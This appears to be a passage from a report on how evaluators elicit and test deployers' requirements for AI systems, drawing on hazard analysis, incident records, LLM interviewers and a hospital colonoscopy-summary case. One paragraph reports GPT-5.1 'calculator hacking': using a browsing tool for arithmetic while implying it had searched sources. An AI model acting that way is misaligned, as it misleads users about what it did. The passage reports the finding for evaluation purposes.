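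Other comparisons favour STPA. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe an analysis of an aircraft's wheel brakes in which STPA found hazards that a standard aerospace procedure had omitted, particularly ones involving software and people. However, STPA's inventor led that analysis. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* also favours STPA over another method, functional hazard analysis. STPA is a sensible first choice for software that interacts with many people and other systems, but these studies don't show that it is enough by itself.

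### Missing requirements in spacecraft and industrial controls

Other industries have recorded failures for decades, and their records suggest how often missing requirements are the cause. In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (1993), Robyn Lutz examined software errors in two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. Lutz classified 87 errors in Voyager and 122 in Galileo as safety-related because their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. Three of the four kinds of error occurred mainly because engineers had not recognised or understood a requirement. Nearly half of the safety-related errors with this cause involved a missing requirement.

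Engineers found these errors while testing the spacecraft, so none of them caused an accident. The sample therefore contains only errors that the tests could find. A missing requirement would probably have gone unnoticed if it applied to a situation nobody thought to test.

*Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) covers problems found after launch as well as in testing. In tests of the two Mars Exploration Rovers, 218 reports of unexpected behaviour concerned the flight software, and 46 of them (21 percent) involved missing or incomplete requirements. So did 11 of 44 critical problems (25 percent) on seven spacecraft already in flight. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because the test reports covered problems of every severity.

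Seven of the 11 cases in flight came from unusual events. In one, a cloud of debris temporarily prevented a spacecraft from working out its position. The other four cases involved hardware that had failed or worn out. Interviews before launch might have missed needs like these, because the engineers learned of them only when the events or failures occurred.

Lutz and Mikulski also recommend studying reports in which the software behaved correctly but surprised someone. One tester sent commands to a unit that was switched off and expected it to reject them, but it carried them out when it restarted. That was the specified behaviour, though it could have been dangerous if an operator had made the same assumption. The bank's agent could have a similar problem if refunds ordered during an outage wait in a queue. An employee might refund the customer manually, and the queued refund would then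 go through as well.

The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, analysed 34 incidents in which industrial control systems had failed. *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, on the trade site FMLink, gives the primary causes.

| Primary cause | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44 percent |
| Changes after the system entered service | 20 percent |
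| Design and implementation | 15 percent |
| Operation and maintenance | 15 percent |
| Installation and commissioning | 6 percent |

About two thirds of the failures therefore began before the system entered service. But the largest category, inadequate specification, accounts for only 15 of the 34 incidents. Even if the 34 had been a random sample, its true share of failures could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 60 percent.

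The incidents in HSE's *Out of control* (2003) weren't a random sample. The book used them to show that obvious defects could have been prevented, so it may have favoured cases with a clear lesson. The analysis hasn't changed since the first edition in 1995, so it's weak evidence about modern software. Its "inadequate specification" category covers badly written requirements as well as missing ones. More recently, NASA attributed 40 percent of 55 high-impact aerospace software failures to absent code, a category that includes missing requirements but isn't limited to them.

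Hindsight probably inflates all these figures, because after an accident an investigator can nearly always think of a requirement that would have prevented it. The studies also have no comparison group of systems that had missing requirements but never failed. They are good evidence that missing requirements contribute to serious failures, but they can't show how many accidents better elicitation would prevent.

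### AI incidents and corrections by staff

AI has similar but less thorough records. The AI Incident Database collects public reports of AI systems that have caused harm or nearly done so, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) tracks AI incidents reported in the news. An evaluator can search them for incidents involving systems like the deployer's and ask what requirement would have prevented each one.

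In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger who had relied on its chatbot. The chatbot had told him that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling, but the airline's policy didn't allow this. For the bank's agent, the resulting requirement is that whatever it says about refunds must match the policy that staff will apply. An evaluator who checked only for offensive or dangerous content would not test for this mistake.

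The case is public because the passenger pursued it. Others may have received a similar answer, been refused a refund and given up. The number of reports of a harm in an incident database depends on how newsworthy the harm is and whether the victim can prove it, as well as on how often it happens. This makes incident databases a poor basis for estimating risks, although they are good for finding examples.

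A deployer's staff produce more detailed evidence whenever they correct a model. If a clinician moves a recommended appointment from ten years away to three, the hospital has both the model's output and the clinician's correction. An evaluator can group such corrections and ask staff about the patterns. This could help identify tacit requirements, because someone may correct the same kind of mistake every week without being able to explain it.

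Corrections show only the errors that someone noticed and fixed. Staff may accept a poor summary because changing it takes too many clicks, just as DNV's surveyors avoided their inspection software. A low correction rate can mean that the model is accurate or that nobody is checking. To find out which, the deployer can have a second person review a random sample of the outputs staff accepted.

Suppose staff rightly correct 4 percent of summaries, and the reviewer finds errors in 2 percent of the summaries staff accepted. The total error rate is then about 5.9 percent (4 + 0.96 × 2), and roughly a third of the errors don't appear in the correction records. The reviewer should note what kinds of errors these are, because staff may consistently overlook the same kind.

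### Learning from millions of conversations

Developers hold far larger records than any deployer. Practitioners told interviewers that their companies rely on internal logs to test deployed systems, but reading users' conversations raises privacy problems. *Clio* (2024), by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a way to find patterns in conversations without people reading them. A language model summarises each conversation, and software groups similar summaries. The model then writes a description of each group, leaving out private details, and the system discards groups that are too small. Analysts see the descriptions of the remaining groups.

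Clio helped Anthropic find mistakes in its own safety filters. The filters had sometimes flagged job seekers who wanted help with their CVs, because a CV contains personal information. They had also flagged conversations about fighting in Dungeons & Dragons. Clio also identified harmful translation requests that the filters had missed. The CV example suggests that any recruitment service needs privacy safeguards that let people use their own details. A researcher imagining privacy risks would be more likely to think of someone trying to obtain another person's data.

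Anthropic later used Clio for its *Economic Index* (2025), which maps the kinds of work that people do with Claude. Evaluators can use such a map to see which uses are common and therefore worth testing, even if no interviewee mentions them. However, Clio protects privacy by discarding small groups of conversations, which hides rare needs. If only three people describe a dangerous problem, their conversations may never appear in the results. Clio's first published analysis covered Anthropic's consumer service, so a bank can't learn much from it about what happens inside the bank's own application.

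In December 2025 OpenAI described production evaluations, which turn past ChatGPT conversations into tests. OpenAI removes identifying details from the conversations, then has a newer model write a fresh reply to the user's last message and another model check that reply for problems such as deception. This uncovered a behaviour that OpenAI called "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browsing tool to do arithmetic but gave the impression that it had searched for information. This finding leads to the requirement that a model must not imply it has consulted sources when it hasn't.

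Test inputs from real use include the typing errors, missing context and odd combinations of requests that invented prompts often lack. But the user in an old conversation was replying to an older model, so if the new model answers differently, nobody knows what the user would have written next. Replaying the bank's conversations could also send real refunds, so the evaluator would need a simulated payment system like the one in the STPA example.

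### Harms that the records miss

Some harms never appear in usage logs. If nobody at the hospital notices that a recommended examination is years too late, the log will show nothing unusual, and the patient's cancer may appear only in another hospital's records. Linking the log to those records would require information that identifies the patient, which privacy-preserving methods remove. To find harms that take a long time to appear, the hospital could follow up a sample of patients, with consent, instead of waiting for a complaint.

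Records also can't cover a use that hasn't begun. Suppose a bank plans to let an AI agent issue refunds, but its chatbot has only answered questions so far. The bank won't have logs of mistaken refunds by AI, but it does have records of refunds by human staff, including complaints, reversals and cases that went to a supervisor. These can show which situations are difficult before the agent handles any. They won't show mistakes specific to the agent, such as ordering thousands of duplicate refunds within minutes, so the bank should also carry out a hazard analysis before launch.

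Even when records exist, outside evaluators often can't get them. Anthropic and OpenAI decide which findings to publish, and a bank may be unable to share conversations without breaking privacy law. The evaluator could instead write a search for the bank to run on its own computers, and receive only counts and anonymised examples. The bank could still leave out embarrassing cases, so the evaluator should ask how many conversations the search covered, how many the bank excluded and why, and compare the results with complaints to a regulator or ombudsman.

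## Language models as interviewers and as simulated deployers

Finding rare needs can take hundreds of interviews, more than most evaluators can afford. Language models could reduce the cost in two ways. A model can interview someone who does the work, such as a hospital clerk, or help a person do so. A model can also play the clerk, in which case nobody from the hospital takes part. Both methods produce a transcript and a list of needs, but only an interview with a real clerk provides evidence about the hospital.

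### A chatbot as the interviewer

*LLMREI* (Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang, 2025) tested a chatbot that interviews people about software they want. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o with either three sentences of instructions or a much longer set that included detailed advice on interviewing. In 33 interviews, participants, mostly computer science students, played a client who wanted software for a hair and nail salon or a ski resort. The researchers had listed eight requirements for the salon and 12 for the resort.

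With the short instructions, the chatbot fully elicited about 61 percent of the requirements and partly elicited another 13 percent. The long instructions did no better, and two of the salon's requirements never came up in the six interviews that used them. Korn and colleagues also compared the chatbot's rated mistakes with those in 18 interviews by trained students, and found about as many in both. They didn't count how many requirements the students elicited, so we can't compare the chatbot's combined 74 percent with a human result.

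The experiment didn't measure tacit needs. Participants had read a description of the client's needs just before the interview, so they only had to repeat it.

The chatbot also introduced its own ideas, asking one client about adding appointment reminders, loyalty programmes or feedback collection. Korn and colleagues noticed that such suggestions sometimes steered the interview. When another client wasn't sure how a customer would make a booking, the chatbot described the process itself. An evaluator reading the notes later could easily mistake the chatbot's ideas for the client's. The chatbot also tended to finish quickly when people seemed short of time, sometimes without asking who else it should talk to, a question that helped Lim find many of UCL's stakeholders.

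### Giving the chatbot a checklist

*ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is an automated test of interviewing skill built from 101 descriptions of websites. GPT-5.1 plays a client who opens with an incomplete request and reveals a missing detail when the interviewer asks about it. Without a special method, the best of seven models uncovered only 32 percent of the missing details.

Most of the same researchers then developed OntoAgent, an interviewer that works through a tree of topics (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026, *From Chat to Interview*). A model builds the tree from other website descriptions, branching from broad subjects such as content to details such as how to sort search results. Before each question, OntoAgent picks the unexplored detail that seems most relevant. It uncovered 69 percent of the missing details, compared with 52 percent for the best alternative and 39 percent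 for Korn's chatbot with the short instructions.

The test suits OntoAgent unusually well because the tree's three main branches (interaction, content and visual style) are also the test's three categories of missing detail. OntoAgent's biggest advantage was in style, where it found 55 percent of the details and the best alternative found 17 percent. The result shows that a checklist helps a great deal when its author knows which subjects matter, but an evaluator interviewing a hospital often doesn't know this.

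To save time, OntoAgent also asks whether the client has any other requirements on a subject after several fruitless questions about it, and drops the subject if the client says no. This is risky, and the fault-tree experiment is a good reason not to rely on the client's answer.

The missing details in this test aren't tacit either, because the simulated client has them in its instructions and can state them perfectly. The test doesn't include knowledge like that of the nurse who can tell that a summary looks wrong but can't say why. Six students also tried OntoAgent in the salon and ski resort scenarios and rated its effectiveness 5.87 out of 7, compared with 5.11 for the next best chatbot. Jin and colleagues report only ratings for these interviews, not the number of requirements found.

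### Helping a human interviewer

A model can also work in the background while a person asks the questions. In *AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, Singhal, Carvalho and Breaux (2026) studied 43 pairs of graduate students at a US university. The interviewees talked about a type of app they used at least once a month, so they had real needs to describe.

Twenty-one interviewers had no interview training but used an AI system that wrote their questions, tracked the topics they had covered and suggested follow-up questions on request. The other 22 had an hour of training and wrote their own questions. A model then extracted users' goals, ranging from general aims to specific functions, from each transcript.

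| Average per interview | AI help, no training | Training, no AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Topics covered | 9.6 | 14.5 |
| Follow-up questions | 33.7 | 16.3 |
| Unplanned questions on new subjects | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Goals extracted | 47.5 | 38.6 |
| Share of goals at the most detailed level | 65 percent | 60 percent |

Interviewers with AI help explored fewer topics in more depth. Their interviews were also longer, which may explain the additional goals, and that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The groups differed in training as well as AI help, so the study can't separate the two effects. Singhal and colleagues also caution that they didn't directly measure whether the requirements were correct, complete or useful.

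The loss of breadth could matter more than the extra detail to an evaluator who wants to learn about unexpected needs. The system added to this loss by discarding topics unfamiliar to the interviewer and keeping the seven or eight most familiar ones. An evaluator preparing to interview endoscopists would probably want to keep the unfamiliar topics and discard the familiar ones.

The interviewers found topic tracking the most useful feature, and 86 percent agreed that it helped. They used only 28 of 140 suggested follow-up questions word for word, partly because many suggestions arrived after the conversation had moved on. A simple display of what is left to ask may therefore help an evaluator more than a model that proposes the next question.

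### Interviewing thousands of people

Anthropic (2025) used a version of Claude called Anthropic Interviewer to question 1,250 professionals about AI in their work. The researchers gave the model their goals and hypotheses, and it drafted an interview plan for them to edit. It then interviewed each person by text for 10 to 15 minutes and helped analyse the transcripts. Anthropic recruited the participants through crowdworking platforms and published the interviews with their consent.

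Interviewing on this scale would make rare needs much easier to find. But if one model follows one plan and the plan omits a subject, the omission affects every interview. Dividing the deployers among several models with independently written plans would reduce this risk.

Almost 98 percent of Anthropic's participants rated their satisfaction at least five out of seven, and 97 percent felt the conversation captured their thoughts well. These ratings don't measure what people never thought to mention. In the interviews, 65 percent said they mainly used AI to work with them on a task rather than do it for them, but only 47 percent of the tasks in Anthropic's records of Claude conversations were of that kind. The two samples contained different people, so Anthropic can't say how much of the gap comes from inaccurate self-reports.

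One microbiologist told the interviewer about a bacterial strain that required certain steps when the cells turned particular colours. People had to see the colours to understand them, and seldom wrote them down. The interview showed that this tacit knowledge existed, but an evaluator who needed the colours for a test would still have to visit the laboratory. A text-only interviewer also misses hesitation and tone of voice, which can show a human interviewer where to probe.

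Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes a much larger round of interviews, with 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries during one week in December 2025. A language model asked everyone the same main questions and adapted its follow-ups. Many people began by talking about productivity but mentioned other hopes, such as time with their families, when the model asked what greater productivity would make possible. Those hopes may have been their deeper motives, or the question may have led them to give more personal answers.

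Unreliability was the most common concern among the people Anthropic interviewed, and 27 percent mentioned it. Accuracy was also the top priority of deployers in the Singapore pilot, but the two groups are very different. Anthropic's interviewees were individuals who already found Claude worth using, and the model asked about their hopes before their concerns. An evaluator could use the same method with bank or hospital staff and start by asking what has gone wrong. Some deployers would refuse to let staff discuss incidents with a chatbot run by their AI supplier, so the evaluator might need a model that runs on the deployer's own computers.

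### Models that play the deployer

*Elicitron* (Ataei, Cheong and colleagues, 2024) replaces human interviewees with simulated users. GPT-4 Turbo generates a varied set of users, and each one describes its actions, observations and difficulties step by step in an imagined use of a product, then answers interview questions. A model identifies the latent needs, which aren't obvious and are hard for people to express. Generating the users one after another, with the earlier ones in the model's context, produced a more varied group than generating each separately.

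Ataei and colleagues report that the simulated users yielded more latent needs than conventional interviews with people. *Bridging HCI and AI Research for the Evaluation of Conversational SE Assistants* (2025) cites a study in which a simulated user's feedback on an interface included a substantial amount that human users hadn't given. A higher count alone doesn't show whether the extra findings are real problems that people overlooked or problems that nobody has.

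Making the output more convincing doesn't help establish what stakeholders need. In *ReqBrain*, Habib, Graziotin and Wagner (2025) trained a small model to write software requirements. They call this generation rather than elicitation because nobody has confirmed that stakeholders need the results. Four software engineers tried to tell 136 of the model's requirements from 136 written by people, and were right 50.7 percent of the time, about the same as guessing.

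One of the model's sample requirements says that a car's anti-lock brakes must release and reapply the brakes on every wheel "except the spinning wheel". An anti-lock system is supposed to release the brake on the wheel that is about to lock, so the requirement is wrong, even though it reads like a proper specification. The engineers also tended to agree that the model had identified needs missing from three educational software projects, but the researchers didn't ask the students the software was intended for, who were best placed to judge.

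For *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, Wang and Siu (2026) interviewed knowledge workers in depth, built a simulated version of each, and asked both the workers and the simulations to assess ideas for AI products. The simulations roughly matched the overall spread of the workers' answers but did not reproduce the answers of the individuals they represented.

A simulation can match overall opinion and still hide differences between groups. Suppose a hospital has 80 doctors and 20 clerks, and that 10 of the doctors and all the clerks consider a summary tool unsafe. A simulation in which 24 doctors and six clerks object would match the total of 30, but it would show the same 30% objection rate in both groups. This would hide the clerks' unanimous objection, which should lead an evaluator to investigate the booking desk.

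### What a simulated deployer can't know

A simulated clerk can draw only on the model's training data and whatever the evaluator supplies. The training data probably include many accounts by hospital staff, which the model can combine in new ways, so it may well suggest needs that the evaluator hadn't considered. But it has no contact with the hospital in question. If the evaluator asks whether clerks there book appointments from unchecked summaries on busy days, the model can plausibly answer yes or no, and what the clerks actually do doesn't affect its answer. A more capable model would make better guesses, but someone would still have to check them.

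By going aboard, the researchers found out when DNV's surveyors wanted to enter faults. A model might have predicted that they would want to do it during short breaks, or just as easily that they preferred to enter everything in the evening.

Repeating the simulation doesn't solve this problem, because the answers from a thousand simulated hospitals all come from one model. If an evaluator applied the Chao2 formula to those answers, the formula would estimate how many more needs the model could produce, not how many needs real hospitals have.

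A model gives more informative answers when it is supplied with complaints, staff corrections or interview transcripts. It is then partly summarising evidence, so the evaluator should have it cite a record for each need it lists. Any need without a record is a guess based on training data. These guesses will probably be better for a well-documented field such as finance than for a booking desk whose routines nobody has written down.

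*UXAgent* (2025) proposes using simulated participants to rehearse a study before recruiting people. An evaluator could practise an interview on a simulated clerk and fix confusing questions, without treating the answers as findings.

### Showing generated needs to real deployers

Supporters of simulation can reply that generated needs don't have to be true if real deployers check them. After asking open questions, an evaluator could show the hospital a list of generated needs instead of a general risk list. "The summary combines two patients' reports" is easier to recognise than "hallucination", and it might remind a clinician of a case. This is a sensible use of a model, because the generated needs could do the most harm by influencing answers to the open questions, and the hospital sees them only afterwards.

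An evaluator who does this should generate the list before the first interview and include it in the baseline for judging which needs are non-obvious. Interviews aren't necessary to think of a need that a model can produce in a minute, though they may still be necessary to confirm it.

None of these studies tested whether such a list helps real deployers report more of their needs. Even for ordinary elicitation with people, there is little evidence on how completely it captures their needs. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a project that traced a workplace chatbot's requirements back to what stakeholders said, but notes that comparative evidence on the completeness of such elicitation is lacking.

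A fair test would give every deployer the same open interview and then randomly assign them to three groups. The first would see the generated list, and the second would see an equally long list written by human evaluators. The third would spend the same amount of time on more open questions. Researchers would count the new needs in each group that a record or a second employee confirmed, and have people rate the severity of each need without knowing which group it came from. They should also count the confirmed needs that deployers raised in the open interview but that weren't on the generated list, because an evaluator who used only the simulation would have missed them.

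The lists should also contain decoys, which are plausible needs that the researchers know the deployer doesn't have. Suppose deployers accept 24 of 60 generated needs and 30 percent of the decoys. If they accept every real need, and accept false ones at the same rate as decoys, only about nine of the 24 are real (9 + 0.3 × 51 ≈ 24). Asking for a date, a record or a witness with each "yes" should reduce false acceptances, and researchers could estimate the reduction from the drop in accepted decoys.

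## Turning a deployer's need into a tested requirement

After a deployer confirms a need, someone still has to turn it into a test by deciding what counts as meeting it, finding suitable inputs and working out how many are enough. Changi General Hospital's colonoscopy tool is an example of how much a need can change during this process. The interview below is invented, but the guidelines and the hospital's tests are real.

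### From "complete" to a pass condition

Suppose an endoscopist tells an interviewer that the summary must be complete. Two people could disagree about whether a summary is complete, so the interviewer asks what would happen if something were missing. The endoscopist describes a patient who came back years too late because a summary had left out some polyps. The interviewer asks whether a wrong number would spoil a summary that got everything else right. The endoscopist says it would, because doctors use the number to help decide when the patient should return.

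The guidelines support this answer. The hospital's tool follows the US task force's rules, which *Navigating the Terrain of Post‐Polypectomy Surveillance* (Tao and Yao, 2026) compares with three other sets. Under the US rules, the timing of the next colonoscopy depends partly on the number of adenomas, precancerous polyps that the laboratory identifies. A patient with one or two small adenomas (under 10 mm) should return after 7 to 10 years, and a patient with three or four after 3 to 5 years. If the tool reports one small adenoma instead of four, the patient could return up to seven years late.

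Reading the guidelines also improves the requirement. Small hyperplastic polyps, another type, don't shorten the US interval, so the evaluator needs to check the number of adenomas as well as the total number of polyps. The tool could get the total right and still get the number of adenomas wrong. The table shows the record before and after these questions.

| Field | After the first answer | After probing |
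|---|---|---|
| Source and context | Endoscopist, answering an open question | Same endoscopist, working backwards from a late return; the unit follows the US guidelines |
| Harm avoided | Not stated | A cancer grows unnoticed because the next colonoscopy is years late |
| Requirement | The summary must be complete | The summary must give the same numbers of polyps and adenomas as the reports |
| Pass condition | None | Both numbers match the specialists' answers; otherwise the whole summary fails |
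| Test cases | None | Old reports, including some with two, three, four and five small adenomas |
| Confirmed by | Nobody | The endoscopist and a second specialist, from the written version |

The test cases concentrate on numbers where a miscount of one changes the recommendation. Counting six small adenomas as seven, for instance, would not change it, because the US interval is three years for both. The evaluator should also keep the endoscopist's original wording. If someone later disputes the pass condition, that wording shows what the endoscopist was worried about, and "complete" may cover other needs that nobody has explored yet.

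### What a stock score would have measured

The hospital's original quality metric could give a polyp count no more weight than a trivial detail. AI Verify Foundation points out that another common metric, "faithfulness", is ambiguous. It can mean either that the source supports a statement or that the source doesn't contradict it. If a report describes four polyps and doesn't mention how well the bowel was cleaned, a summary that adds "the bowel was well cleaned" would fail the first test but pass the second.

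| Statement in the summary | Backed up by the report? | Free of contradiction? |
|---|---|---|
| "An 8 mm polyp was removed from the rectum", with the other three left out | Yes | Yes |
| "The bowel was well cleaned" | No | Yes |
| "Only one polyp was found" | No | No |

The first statement passes under both meanings, even though the summary omits three polyps. The second, which passes only under the looser meaning, could also matter because the Asia-Pacific guidelines allow a ten-year interval only after a high-quality examination. An evaluator who uses a faithfulness score therefore needs to read the scoring instructions and add a separate check for omissions.

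AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes how SoftServe, the hospital's tester, wrote its own checks in Python. The scripts compared the tool's eight facts and its recommendation with answers that hospital staff and specialists had prepared. SoftServe also designed consistency checks. For example, a summary that reports no adenomas can't give a size for the largest one, and the recommendation has to follow from the guidelines.

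Checking the facts separately mattered because the tool sometimes gave the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong. This can happen when several findings lead to the same interval. Under the US guidelines, a patient with a 12 mm adenoma is due back in three years whether they have two adenomas or four, so a test of the recommendation alone would miss an error in the count. The same error could harm a patient whose adenomas are all small, because the count then affects the interval.

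The checks also had gaps. SoftServe's scripts lacked rules for a few unusual cases, and the reasons for some recommendations were unclear when compared with the guidelines. SoftServe planned to check the specialists' answers for consistency but didn't during the pilot, so an error in the answer key could have made a correct summary fail. The hospital had also changed the prompt so that the tool listed the facts in a fixed format for the scripts. Clinicians normally read a paragraph, which could contain a mistake that the list doesn't.

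### Criteria that change as people read outputs

Even a careful interview won't produce a final set of criteria. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners develop automated checks for a language model that picked out well-known names from 100 tweets. The participants graded outputs as good or bad while a tool called EvalGen generated checks to match their criteria. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output. Five reinterpreted criteria they already had, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift.

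Two participants, for example, began by requiring every name in an output to be a proper noun. After seeing how often the model broke this rule, they wanted to require it only for most names, which lowers the standard to what the model can do. Another participant hadn't considered whether "#Nike" should count as a name until it appeared in an output. Deciding that question clarifies what the participant wanted. At the hospital, the equivalent of lowering the standard would be to accept a count that is "roughly right" because the tool often misses one polyp.

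Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, because new outputs keep raising new questions. Their participants were experienced developers who spent at most 40 minutes on a low-stakes task, so they may have held their criteria less firmly than an endoscopist would.

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked people with more at stake in the subject to write criteria for AI advice. Five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services wrote criteria first from the request alone, then after reading three outputs. Five language models did the same.

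The experts drew on knowledge that the request didn't contain. For a prompt about breakfast cereal, one dietitian wanted the recommended cereals to have less than 20 percent of the daily value for added sugar. Lay users cared more about layout, plain language and cost, and the models mostly restated the request. For the cereal prompt, one model's requirements included explaining how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, while a dietitian wanted the answer to avoid that term.

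Reading outputs both helped and narrowed the experts' thinking. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet only after an output recommended it. But before seeing any outputs, the dietitians averaged 2.6 criteria about asking the user follow-up questions, and afterwards they averaged only 0.6. Their average for understandable wording rose from zero to 4.2. The dietitians may have felt they had already covered follow-up questions, but Szymanski and colleagues suspect that the outputs also drew people's attention to what those outputs contained. All the groups' criteria became more alike after they read the outputs, so agreement reached after reading the same outputs is weaker evidence than agreement reached before.

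The models in this study date from 2024 and had minimal instructions, so current ones would probably write better criteria. Szymanski and colleagues also didn't test whether any group's criteria led to more reliable scores.

### What later work adds

More recent studies have made it quicker to collect criteria from experts. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026) gathered 3,853 critiques of AI-written business briefs from 411 finance professionals. Each professional compared three briefs, chose the best and wrote what would improve it, all in under five minutes per set. The researchers derived scoring criteria from the critiques and had a language model revise the briefs. In a blind comparison, 100 other professionals rated the revised briefs higher than the briefs first chosen as best.

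Ling and colleagues also tried revising the briefs using only the votes. Votes worked better for removing irrelevant material, while written critiques led to improvements that drew more on financial knowledge. An evaluator should therefore ask a clinician whether a summary is bad and why. But someone comparing three summaries may not notice a polyp missing from all three, so critiques can't replace criteria written from the original reports.

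A model can also learn from the comments experts make in their ordinary work. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) describes a method in which one model uses the current criteria to predict an expert's comments on a document, and a second model revises the criteria where the predictions differ from the real comments. For a hospital, the comments could be clinicians' corrections to summaries.

*The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) found that, in legal work, models are better at generating criteria than at choosing which to keep. The choice matters because an evaluator can't apply a criterion that isn't on the list. One sensible approach, after the open interviews, is to have a model propose a long list and the deployer's staff choose from it.

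Some methods choose criteria by how well they separate systems, which is risky for safety. *Rubricon* (2026) drafts five sets of criteria and starts with the one that best separates strong responses from weak ones. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) draws on a researcher's 12 weeks with a team building a chatbot for university teachers. That team did something similar by hand. If most outputs got perfect scores on a criterion, the technical lead thought it might be unimportant and tried another.

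Removing a criterion that every candidate passes makes sense when choosing between two models, because it does little to help the evaluator decide which to buy. But a safety test is also needed to check later versions. If every candidate tool keeps patients' reports separate today, the hospital still needs to know whether the next version does, and removing the criterion would leave nobody checking for a dangerous failure.

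### Revising criteria without fitting them to the system

An evaluator has to be able to improve the criteria without basing the standard for "good enough" on the system's results. The simplest protection is to have specialists write their criteria from the source reports before they see any summaries, as Szymanski and colleagues recommend. The evaluator can then divide the reports into a development set, for revising the criteria, and a held-out set that nobody uses until the criteria are final.

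While working on the development set, specialists should read summaries from several models, plus some with deliberate errors, so that they don't get used to one system's habits. Another useful technique, from *Rubricon*, is to write responses that satisfy all the current criteria and then look for what is still wrong with them. If a summary passes with the right number of polyps but the sizes attached to the wrong ones, the list needs another criterion.

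Each change to the test should have a written reason that refers to the harm. For example, a team might change how the test counts polyps because a specialist confirmed that the laboratory sometimes reports one polyp as two fragments. A tool's inability to meet a criterion is a reason to fix the tool or restrict its use, not to change the test. Someone who hasn't seen the scores should approve any change that makes a criterion easier to pass.

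The evaluator then fixes the criteria before collecting results. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes storing predictions, prompts, scoring scripts and pass conditions in a version-controlled file beforehand, so any later change would be visible. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites research showing that AI judges of safety are sensitive to how criteria are phrased. Even a small rewording should therefore count as a new version.

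The system has to stay fixed as well. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes competitions in which organisers keep the tasks secret until participants have submitted their models. A hospital can apply the same rule by keeping the held-out reports from whoever writes the tool's prompt. AI Verify Foundation mentions that the prompt at Changi may have fitted the test cases too closely, though nobody had investigated this.

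An evaluator can also write a procedure, then test it on a model that didn't exist at the time. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, studied researchers who adjust a model's settings until they get the result they want. In one task, models judged whether AI had written peer reviews from 2020, before such tools were widely available, so a finding that AI wrote a substantial share of them would be false. Across 20 models, settings that produced a false result on one model failed to do so on the next in about 74 percent of cases. The figure was 73 percent in a second task, about calorie intake.

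More than a quarter of the false results carried over, so a new model is a useful but incomplete check. Testing a new model also doesn't show whether the hospital's current tool is safe. Held-out reports are more useful for that, and the evaluator can repeat the fixed test when the developer releases an upgrade.

### Severity before frequency

The evaluator usually has more requirements than time to test them. The evaluator should begin with the most severe failures, however rare, because the number of people who mention a need is a poor guide to how serious it is. Among equally severe failures, those likely to affect the most people come first.

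The results should also show severe failures separately. Gautam and colleagues score each conversation from 0, for a critical failure, to 4, and convert the average to a scale of 100. Suppose one tool produces 96 perfect summaries and four critical failures, while another makes a minor mistake that loses one point in all 100. The first tool would score 96 and the second 75, although only the first had critical failures.

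- First tool: (96 × 4 + 4 × 0) ÷ 400 = 96 out of 100, with 4 percent critical failures
- Second tool: (100 × 3) ÷ 400 = 75 out of 100, with no critical failures

The tool that endangers four patients has the better average. Gautam and colleagues therefore report the rate of critical failures alongside the average. One of Shankar's participants similarly said that some criteria can fail occasionally while others "must absolutely pass".

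An AI judge can undo this work by missing severe failures. In Gautam's experiment, the smallest judge passed or rated as low severity 44 percent of the cases that a much stronger model rated critical or high. Two larger judges did so for about 10 percent of these cases. Before relying on a judge, an evaluator should test it on known severe failures and count how many it misses. For a polyp count, the evaluator can avoid the problem by using a script to compare the two numbers.

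### When deployers need different things

Two hospitals can agree on how many adenomas a patient had and still need different recommendations. Tao and Yao's comparison shows how much follow-up intervals vary for small adenomas without other worrying features.

| Small adenomas | US | European | British | Asia-Pacific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 7–10 years | Routine screening, or 10 years | Routine screening | Routine screening, or 10 years |
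| 3–4 | 3–5 years | Routine screening, or 10 years | Routine screening | 3 years |
| 5–10 | 3 years | 3 years | 3 years | 3 years |

Reporting one adenoma instead of four changes the recommendation under the US and Asia-Pacific guidelines but not under the other two. Reporting four instead of five matters a great deal in Europe. An evaluator who averaged the hospitals' answers would get an interval that none of them uses. The solution is to test the count the same way everywhere and let each hospital supply its own rule for turning it into a recommendation.

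Some disagreements come from mistakes. The US task force's 2012 guidelines recommended 5 to 10 years for one or two small adenomas, so a hospital that asks for five years may be using the old edition. The record should state the edition of any guideline it relies on.

Other differences are real disagreements about which risks to accept. One hospital may want a recommendation for every patient because it is short of specialists, while another wants the tool to refer every doubtful case to a doctor. The evaluator can measure how often the tool is wrong and how often it refers a case, then let each hospital set its own limits. If patients would bear the added risk of a looser limit, the hospital should ask them too.

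### Shared benchmarks and local tests

A requirement belongs in a shared benchmark if many deployers have it, they agree on the right answer, and the test inputs can be shared without exposing private information. Counting adenomas in invented or properly anonymised reports could qualify. Local tests should cover the hospital's abbreviations, its choice of guidelines, the layout of its laboratory reports and how its clerks use the summaries.

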